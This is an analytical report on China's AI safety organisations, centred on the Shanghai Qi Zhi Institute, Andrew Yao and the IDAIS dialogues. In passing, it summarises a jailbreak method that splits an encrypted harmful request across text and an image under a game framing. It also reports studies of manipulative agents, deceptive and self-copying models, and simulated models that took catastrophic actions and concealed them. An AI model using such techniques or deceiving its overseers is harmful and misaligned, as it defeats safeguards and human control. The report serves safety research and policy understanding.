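# The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute among China's AI safety organisations and their foreign partners

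## What the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is and what Andrew Yao does there

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) researches artificial intelligence and computer science. Its dean is Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The institute carries his Chinese given name, Qizhi. It has two main links to AI safety, the field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. In July 2025 it was also a partner in the Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which Chinese, Western and other scientists sign statements on severe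 AI risks.

Yao also runs two units of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and some of the institute's researchers hold Tsinghua posts. So when Yao signs a safety statement, or an analyst credits him with influencing policy, it is often unclear whether the institute was involved.

### Form, funding and training

The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counts the institute among the city's "new-type research and development institutions" in its 2025 report. Shanghai has registered 36 of these labs, which have government support but work outside the ministries. National guidance from 2019 lets such a body register as a non-profit, a public institution or a company, so the institute's legal form is not clear from the label.

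The commission describes its funding model for these bodies only in general terms. Each body gets steady support for three to five years and a budget with a "negative list" of things it may not spend money on. Officers track its progress against milestones. The commission publishes no budget or headcount for Qi Zhi, and neither its report nor the institute's home page includes a founding date.

The commission's entry on the institute covers privacy-preserving computation (ways of computing on data without revealing it), autonomous driving, computer architecture and medical AI. The partners are Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto, and the one achievement the commission highlights is camera-based driver assistance, now in wide use. The entry does not mention AI safety. A city agency promoting its laboratories will tend to favour products, so the omission is weak evidence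 of what the researchers work on, though better evidence of what the city thinks it is funding.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute devotes considerable space on its home page to doctoral training. It trains students jointly with Shanghai universities, chiefly Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji, East China Normal and ShanghaiTech. It is also asking the education ministry for a separate quota of doctoral places under a scheme called SQZ Future Scholars, which suggests that it currently depends on the universities for places. Yao attended the scheme's launch on 19 September 2025 with representatives of two of the universities and an official of the science commission.

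The institute also shares research staff with the universities. In 2025, the group of Jiang Li, one of the institute's principal investigators (researchers who lead their own groups), won an outstanding paper award at the ACM Multimedia conference. The institute credited a part-time researcher and a jointly trained doctoral student as first authors.

### How much of the research concerns AI safety

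The institute's 2025 notices about its researchers' conference papers give a fair picture of its interests. Of the ten notices, four are for Robotics: Science and Systems, three for CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and one each for cryptography, language processing and general machine learning, though the cryptography notice covers work by three investigators. Quantum computing appears in the institute's news through a September 2025 forum on quantum AI. The nearest thing to chip research is the computer architecture listed in the commission's entry.

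The institute also hosted its own forum at the World AI Conference, Shanghai's yearly AI gathering, on 27 July 2025. More than 700 people came and over 8,000 watched online. The forum's announced themes were AI in robots, information security and industrial uses. Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to a whole society, was not among them, although the institute had helped bring scientists to Shanghai that month to discuss it.

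These notices name fifteen researchers besides Yao, counting Jiang Li. Two of them, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, also appear in international work on AI safety.

He Tianxing, on the home page *Tianxing He*, gives AI safety and "AI-driven simulation or gaming" as research interests. Of the first ten research projects on the page, three study attacks on AI systems:

- In a paper for ACL 2025, the language-processing conference, He Tianxing and colleagues broke the safeguards of models that handle both text and images. They disguised a harmful request by encryption, spread it across a prompt and a picture for the model to decrypt, and framed the whole task as video game production.
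- Another team placed malicious agents inside a system of several cooperating AI agents. By subtle manipulation of prompts, the agents served their own interests while the system went on doing its main job. The four types have the names Scapegoater, Boaster, Self-Dealer and Free-Rider.
- The third project is a method for inferring whether a given item was in the training data of an image-generating model, without access to the model's internals.

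A fourth project, which tests language models on cryptography, could count as either safety research or capability testing. It uses 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking challenges and 18 proofs. Chen Yilei, a cryptographer at the institute, is a co-author. The remaining six projects have little to do with safety. They include a simulated city economy, a simulation of vaccine hesitancy and a comparison of how well language models and anime fans do emotionally supportive role-play. He Tianxing advertises two jobs at the Shanghai institute, one of them for a video game developer.

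Xu Wei's work leans towards systems engineering. Tsinghua University's *Xu Wei Research Group* lists four lines of research. One is AI security, which covers jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to drop its safeguards), factual errors and leaks of private data. The others are reliable applications for places such as hospitals, privacy-preserving computation, and the efficient training and running of large models. The selected publications on *Wei Xu's Home Page* are mostly about data centres, privacy and blockchains, and include a 2020 blockchain paper co-written with Yao. A few deal with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a model misread it.

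If He Tianxing and Xu Wei are both counted fully as safety researchers, they make up 13 per cent of the fifteen people. Their lists of projects and research lines suggest that roughly three-tenths of He's effort and a quarter of Xu's go to AI safety, which would lower the share to about 4 per cent. The share would be much higher if cryptography counted as AI safety, but that seems a stretch, since most cryptography would be just as useful in a world without AI. The fifteen are also only the people who appeared in the institute's news in 2025, and others at the institute may do safety work that the notices don't show. Even so, the institute would need several more safety groups for safety to be one of its main activities.

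He Tianxing's three attack papers deal with misuse, manipulation and privacy in existing systems. None of them tests whether an advanced system might escape human control, the danger Yao talks about in public.

### Yao's posts and his public views

Yao was born in Shanghai and earned his first degree in Taiwan and doctorates at Harvard and Illinois. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before joining Tsinghua in 2004. He founded the Yao Class there, an elite undergraduate programme in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which houses the programme, and of the university's College of AI, founded in 2024.

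Yao's political standing owes much to this teaching. On 11 June 2024, as Yao marked twenty years at Tsinghua, Xi Jinping replied to a letter from him. Xi wrote to Yao in his role as a Tsinghua professor, about training talent and advancing research.

The College of AI employs its own safety researchers. One of them, Dong Yinpeng, has been an assistant professor there since February 2025 and is also assistant to the dean. Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG* lists the safety and alignment of large models among his fields (alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend). Some of the safety work under Yao's direction therefore takes place in Beijing, with no visible tie to the Shanghai institute.

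Yao was interested in controlling advanced AI before ChatGPT was released. In a lecture in Shanghai in August 2020, he presented "controllable super AI" as one of three new research directions, according to Tongji University's *CAS Academician YAO Qizhi, Turing Award Winner, appointed as Honorary Professor* (2020). The other two were the topology of neural networks and privacy-preserving learning.

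Yao gave a more practical warning at the World AI Conference in July 2024. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reported him as saying that AI had made data security a hundred times harder to manage. In the same speech, he said that if AI made everyone ten times as efficient, world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion.

A year later, at the 2025 conference, Yao gave an interview to the news outlet Yicai. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his main argument, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. In theoretical computer science, Yao's field, a designer can often prove what an algorithm will do, or how hard a code is to break under stated assumptions. Nobody can yet give a comparable proof for the behaviour of a large trained model. Yao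 was more guarded about loss of control, pointing out that several experts expect AI to become smarter than people and hard to control. He thought people everywhere could live better if safety governance went well.

In that interview he also promoted Shanghai, saying it has the timing, location and people to become one of the world's most important hubs for AI safety governance and can attract experts from abroad. As dean of a city-backed institute he has an interest in saying so, though the meeting that July did bring such experts. At the same conference he worried about a digital divide if a few countries or companies keep AI development to themselves, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

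The most recent position linked to Yao is a joint statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, which participants drafted and signed at the fifth IDAIS meeting. Yao took part in the meeting, held in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release, and delay where needed, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They treated loss of control as a later risk and said current cybersecurity problems should serve as a warning of it. The emphasis differs noticeably from that of Yao's 2025 interview,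 but a joint statement is weak evidence of one signatory's priorities.

### Acts of the institute and acts of its dean

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says CnAISDA's structure elevates key "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing and contacts to move an idea into government policy, and names Yao as one of them. Yao holds three deanships, so his role alone does not show that the Shanghai institute was involved. That would require evidence that the institute organised, paid for or staffed some of the work, or put its name to it.

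Yao's record on that test is mixed. According to the institute's home page, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel and Turing laureate, visited Shanghai in July 2025 at the invitation of Yao, its dean. The IDAIS site, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists Yao among the signatories to that month's statement, first as dean of the institute and then as dean of the two Tsinghua units. But the London meeting was organised by the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs IDAIS, with an Oxford University institute, and Yao's Tsinghua institute announced the result under the headline *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Yao's part in London should therefore be credited to him, and perhaps to Tsinghua, unless there is evidence that the Shanghai institute contributed.

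Xu Wei is a harder case. Xu presided over the institute's doctoral ceremony in September 2025 as one of its principal investigators, but five months earlier a Singapore meeting on AI safety research listed Xu as "Deputy Dean, Tsinghua University" (Singapore Conference on AI, *Wei XU*, 2025). That meeting led to the Singapore Consensus, a document on priorities for safety research, which the American research organisation FAR.AI lists among Xu's publications in its profile *Wei Xu*. Xu's own home page names only the Tsinghua post. These sources connect the institute to the Singapore work only through Xu, whom it shares with Tsinghua.

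The institute and Tsinghua share credit for He Tianxing's work. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the post of principal investigator at the institute before the Tsinghua professorship. The institute also counts He Tianxing among its authors at ACL 2025, and the only paper labelled ACL 2025 on He Tianxing's page is the one on breaking safeguards, so both employers can reasonably claim it. But the monthly AI safety lunch that He Tianxing runs for students and researchers counts as Tsinghua's, because it carries the name of IIIS and meets on the Tsinghua campus in Beijing.

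Track 1 diplomacy means talks between governments, where each delegate speaks for a state. AI was among the subjects when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*. After a further meeting in November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

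Track 2 talks are held between unofficial experts from different countries. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of one such meeting, at which former officials and specialists from both countries talked off the record in Beijing for four days. IDAIS is also Track 2. Its participants can speak more freely than diplomats because what they say does not bind their governments. Likewise, an institution's name after a signature may show only where the signatory works.

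## How the institute differs from China's other AI safety bodies

Accounts of AI safety in China usually mention four other organisations: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tsinghua University and Concordia AI. They are easiest to tell apart by their roles. A safety body can do technical research, developing ways to make AI systems safer or showing how they fail. It can test models, running the same tasks on many systems to find out what dangerous things they can do and how readily they do them. It can advise on laws and standards. It can also convene people who would otherwise seldom talk, often Chinese and Western scientists.

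### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the easiest of the four to confuse with the Qi Zhi Institute. Both are state-backed labs in Shanghai, and the *Profile* by MERICS, a German think tank on China, puts the laboratory in the same official class, "new-type research institutions". But the laboratory does far more safety work than the institute, especially testing.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's tests of 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The tests covered five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, models that copy themselves to other machines, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. In the deception tests, flaws in only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data were enough to make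 a model dishonest on other subjects.

The team also tried remedies. One training method made models harder to manipulate, cutting shifts in their opinions by up to 62 per cent. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also builds models, but its own were not among the 13.

The tests follow a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. The first round covered 18 models and found none past a red line. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI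 safety institute's testing software, for that round. This should make the results easier to compare with British ones.

Zhou Bowen has directed the laboratory since July 2024, after running AI research at the retailer JD.com and serving as chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group. Zhou is known for the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in March 2026 Zhou also became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards. The four vice-chairs come from government-linked cybersecurity, police and telecoms bodies. The post gives Zhou's policy advice a direct route into national standards, and nobody at the Qi Zhi Institute has a comparable post on the working group.

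### The Beijing Academy of AI

BAAI is a state-backed lab in Beijing that develops AI models and runs FlagEval, a platform for testing them. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) count BAAI among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety testing, but add that the quality of these members' tests is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

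Its yearly conference brings foreign and Chinese researchers together. A safety panel there in June 2024 gave the first clear sign that China might set up its own AI safety institute. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments from Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

In March 2025 the United States added BAAI to the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations, which are usually listed for alleged ties to military activity. Organisations under US jurisdiction need a licence to trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still allowed, so an American can speak at a BAAI conference. But the line between a technical conversation about AI and a transfer of technology is unclear, and AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage contact. The listing gives American scientists a practical reason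 to prefer other Chinese hosts.

### Tsinghua's policy institutes

Tsinghua does technical safety research in the two units that Yao runs. Its policy work takes place elsewhere in the university, mainly in two institutes.

Xue Lan heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which held at least three events on AI governance in July 2026. With the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, it held an official side event of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which drew nearly 200 people (I-AIIG, 2026). Two days later, more than 40 senior officials, researchers and company representatives joined I-AIIG for a closed-door discussion of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes a later forum in Shanghai with more than 300 participants.

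Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including that AI must always remain under human control.

The Center for International Security and Strategy, led by former vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, it joined I-AIIG, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in hosting a Track 2 workshop on crises caused by advanced AI. Most of these hosts had run a similar workshop in Shanghai the previous July. Carnegie also published the paper by Singer and colleagues, the fullest account of CnAISDA. The paper's assessments of these Tsinghua institutes therefore come from an organisation that works with them.

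### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is not a founding member of CnAISDA. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) describes Concordia as a social enterprise in Beijing that Tse founded and runs.

In July 2026, Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, with an interactive website, and released a second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It also held a forum on frontier and agent safety at the World AI Conference that month. Speakers included Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

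The monitoring platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The first report covered models from 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry.

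The loss-of-control figure is based partly on a test of honesty, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities and plans. The test is a sensible warning sign, but it measures the danger only indirectly. By the first quarter of 2026, the platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. According to an August update, risk indices had risen severalfold.

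Concordia AI's newsletter is also one of the main English-language sources on the other bodies, several of which are Concordia's partners. Concordia writes in detail and is often careful about what remains unclear, but it can't independently judge a framework it helped to write.

The table sets the Qi Zhi Institute beside the others.

| Organisation | Technical research | Testing of models | Policy advice | Convening |
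|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | A few researchers, some shared with Tsinghua | Only within research papers | None visible under its own name | Co-host of CnAISDA's launch; partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safer training methods; checking of AI-written code | 18 models in 2025, 13 in 2026 | Risk framework; Zhou chairs a standards group | Co-organiser of a science plenary at the 2025 World AI Conference |
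| BAAI | Mainly model development | FlagEval; red-teaming with Singapore | Less prominent | Yearly conference with safety sessions |
| Tsinghua's policy institutes | Done elsewhere in the university | Done elsewhere in the university | Xue Lan advises the State Council | UN side events, forums and security talks |
| Concordia AI | Some, often with partners | Risk monitoring platform | Yearly report; co-author of the risk framework | Forums and crisis workshops |

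### How CnAISDA brings them together

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, institutes from nine countries and the EU held their first meeting as a network, without China. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the search company Baidu, had already publicly called for a Chinese counterpart in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

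Several groups seem to have competed in 2024 to act as China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites that purported to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, made the best-documented bid. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

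That second name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so either Zeng already knew of the official plan or its founders later adopted the name on the slide. Either way, the rivals seem to have merged, at least in part. Zeng's employer became a founding member, and CnAISDA's website lists him among its leaders. In March 2026, the World Internet Conference (2026) also still listed him as dean of a separate body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is the city's own safety institute.

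CnAISDA has eight founding institutions, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts into three groups. The universities and research institutes are Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation. The state-backed labs are BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute. The think tanks, both under the industry ministry, are the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which mostly supports industry.

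The founders launched the association in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG and the Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the event. Xue Lan introduced the association, and Yao gave a keynote on the growth of technical safety teams in China. Some sources give June 2025 as the founding date, perhaps because Singer and colleagues published their paper that month.

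A document at the launch made six proposals:

1. The UN should be the central platform for AI governance, with safety institutes holding a dialogue on common risks and helping to curb dangerous models.
2. Countries should work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, with early warning for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.
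4. Researchers, companies and governments should share information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. Governments should support international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Leading AI countries should help developing ones to build up their capacity for AI governance.

The third proposal is closest to Yao's concerns. Its English version calls for "early warning thresholds", which suggests fixed limits that would trigger a response. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems and does not mention thresholds. Neither version would bind Chinese developers.

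The association had few visible means to pursue these aims. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called the association a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. An AI Frontiers article described the same lack of staff and money in October 2025, but it has the same authors as the Carnegie paper and adds little independent support.

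CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said there that the association had government support. This was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support.

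The plenary also released a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The new version added a promise to join global dialogues on safety, but its clause on frontier risks was vaguer and no longer mentioned agents or AI in robots. Concordia AI says the original 17 companies and five new ones signed, while AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round.

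A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. At that year's conference, Tse told Sixth Tone that Chinese experts were talking more about cybersecurity and infrastructure. The speakers at the CnAISDA event covered how to test models and whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. These subjects are closer to the technical work of other safety institutes than the Paris proposals were, but the event was only a discussion. CnAISDA also had four co-hosts, so the event is weak evidence that it had its own staff by then.

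### What the institute adds to Tsinghua

Three of those four co-hosts were Tsinghua units: I-AIIG, Fu Ying's centre and Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua too. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists only Tsinghua posts for Yao and Xu Wei, who spoke at the event, and credits the safety benchmarks Yao presented to a Tsinghua team. The Qi Zhi Institute appears only in the list of founders.

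The institute's clearest contribution is therefore the Paris launch, the association's first appearance. The institute itself co-hosted the event, which put a Shanghai lab alongside a Beijing university. But the July 2026 event suggests that one of Yao's Tsinghua units could have played the same role.

The institute also contributes some research. *Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper on which Tsinghua and Qi Zhi researchers collaborated, tested 12 language models as decision-makers in 14,400 simulations of emergencies such as wars and pandemics. Xu Wei was a senior author. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide what they had done. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Simulated wars differ greatly from real ones, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Still, of the safety work with a Qi Zhi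 name on it, this paper is the most relevant to the loss of control that Yao warns about. Concordia AI lists Xu only as a Tsinghua vice dean, so the university has at least an equal claim to the paper.

Abroad, the institute gives Yao an affiliation separate from Tsinghua. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists him on its steering committee under the Qi Zhi Institute, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin under Tsinghua. This may be useful to a committee that wants a range of institutions, though contributors take part as individuals.

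Shanghai already has a founding member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tsinghua's institutes can hold events in the city without Qi Zhi's help, as they did in July 2026. But Qi Zhi's ties to the city government could make it a useful local partner when Yao brings foreign scientists to Shanghai.

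## Working with the Safe AI Forum and Western scientists

Yao was working with Western scientists on AI risk almost two years before the Qi Zhi Institute helped to host them. In October 2023 he convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Four more have followed, and Yao has signed the statement from every meeting.

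The four founding conveners of the dialogues lend their names and contacts to the whole series, while a host or partner helps to organise a single meeting. Signatories endorse that meeting's statement, and guests, often officials or executives, come to hear about the statement and discuss it. Yao is a convener and a regular signatory. The institute has been a partner once, in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

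Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the 2024 meeting in Venice on its second day with a group of policymakers, and is also listed as a signatory.

### The Safe AI Forum and its money

FAR.AI organised the first meeting in the series with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell's research centre at Berkeley) and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosted it at its country house near Oxford, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now runs the series. Heide still leads SAIF.

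SAIF started as a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI, a common American arrangement in which an established charity receives grants for a new group that does not yet have charitable status. FAR.AI announced the separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but another of its pages, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates it to the second half of 2024. Either way, SAIF was independent by the time of the Shanghai meeting. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. Besides the dialogues, SAIF does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops, according to its *Our mission*.

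Several funders publish their grants to SAIF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists another $580,000 recommended from Tallinn in a separate grant round that year. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 that Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended for SAIF's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

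These grants total about $2.7 million. SAIF may have received less, since funders do not always pay a recommended grant in full, or more, since it may have other donors. None of these funders is Chinese, and Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both give heavily to groups that worry about extreme AI risks. Two of the four IDAIS conveners are Chinese, and Chinese institutions were partners in two of the five meetings, so calling IDAIS a Western project with Chinese guests seems too strong, although a sceptic in Beijing could do so on the basis of its funding.

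### How a dialogue works

Each dialogue lasts two to four days and begins with closed sessions on a few subjects. In Beijing in March 2024, participants compared research agendas and possible forms of regulation. In Venice that September, they discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and ways to verify developers' and governments' claims about their systems.

The discussions lead to a draft statement, which the participants finalise and sign. In Venice, this took up the first half of the event, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese.

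At three of the meetings, the scientists then presented their text to people with more power to act on it: senior Chinese officials and chief executives in Beijing, policymakers in Venice, and officials and technology executives in Shanghai. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but this is a host's account of a private meeting. Because the scientists finish the text first, officials cannot weaken it, but they also have no stake in the wording.

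Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, SAIF's partner in Venice, so the comparison comes from a friendly source.

| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation | A third of AI research budgets for safety; coordinated global action |
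| Beijing, March 2024 | SAIF, with BAAI | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness agreements; safety assurance frameworks; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | SAIF, with the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety assurance from developers; verifiable red lines; research on safe design |
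| London, April 2026 | SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Testing and delayed release of dangerous models; stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological misuse |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting to 18–20 October, while the IDAIS site gives 31 October, which may be when the statement came out.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July and ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. It covered deception by AI systems and the possibility that such systems could escape human control. The signatories argued that some systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described these risks as future ones.

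The statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus, calls for three measures. Developers should have to give assurance that their advanced models are safe, by rigorously evaluating and red-teaming them and monitoring them before and after release. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The third measure is investment in systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on safeguards added later.

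The evidence of deception makes the first two demands harder to meet. A model that can deceive its developer may behave well in a test and badly afterwards, so passing the test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An inspector checking compliance with a red line would face the same problem. Safe design could in principle avoid it, if engineers could establish a system's limits without relying on how it behaves under observation. Yao made a similar point when he complained, as Jin reported that month, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Safe design is also probably the furthest of the three demands from being practical.

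One of the Beijing red lines had banned developing systems that can deceive their creators. If the Shanghai signatories were right about existing models, some developers had arguably crossed that line within sixteen months.

It is unclear what the Qi Zhi Institute contributed as a partner, though its best-documented contribution is an invitation. Partners in such meetings can supply money, a venue, staff or introductions, and sometimes little more than their name.

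### Hinton's visit

Geoffrey Hinton came to Shanghai at Yao's invitation, according to the institute. Concordia AI believes it was his first visit to China. Hinton had signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, so if Concordia is right, he either joined the meeting there remotely or signed without attending.

On 24 July, while the dialogue was under way, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the party's 24-member Politburo. Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, also attended. Chen told them that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and said that AI must remain under human control.

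The official summaries of both meetings leave out which risks the participants discussed. Concordia AI thinks loss of control probably came up, since Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about such dangers. He also proposed that countries cooperate by each doing their own research on making AI beneficial and sharing the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

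The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes Chen's guests as experts attending the World AI Conference. The conference, SAIF and the institute may therefore all deserve some credit for bringing Hinton and Chen together. Yao's invitation to Hinton is decent evidence that the institute helped, but Yao could just as easily have been acting as a convener of IDAIS.

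### Who signed

The signatory lists may also show the institute's role. The counts below come from a mirror copy of the IDAIS site, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which covers the first four meetings.

| Statement | Names listed | Qi Zhi posts | Shanghai AI Laboratory posts | BAAI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
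| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Yao was the institute's only signatory in Oxford and Beijing. He Tianxing joined him in Venice, and Xu Wei joined them both in Shanghai. This is weak evidence that the institute's presence grew until it became a partner. All three also list posts at Tsinghua, and nobody signed any of the four statements with a Qi Zhi post alone. The numbers are also so small that one extra invitation would change the pattern.

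The Beijing list calls Hinton a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize seven months after that meeting, so somebody must have updated the lists' titles afterwards. Yao's Qi Zhi title may also have been added to the early lists later. In 2023, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* listed his posts at Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong first.

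Some names may be missing too. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory in Venice, but the mirror copy omits him. For Shanghai, Yicai Global wrote that Hinton signed with "over 20" experts, which fits poorly with a count of 31. The Oxford list is better supported, since ITU credits that statement to the same 19 people.

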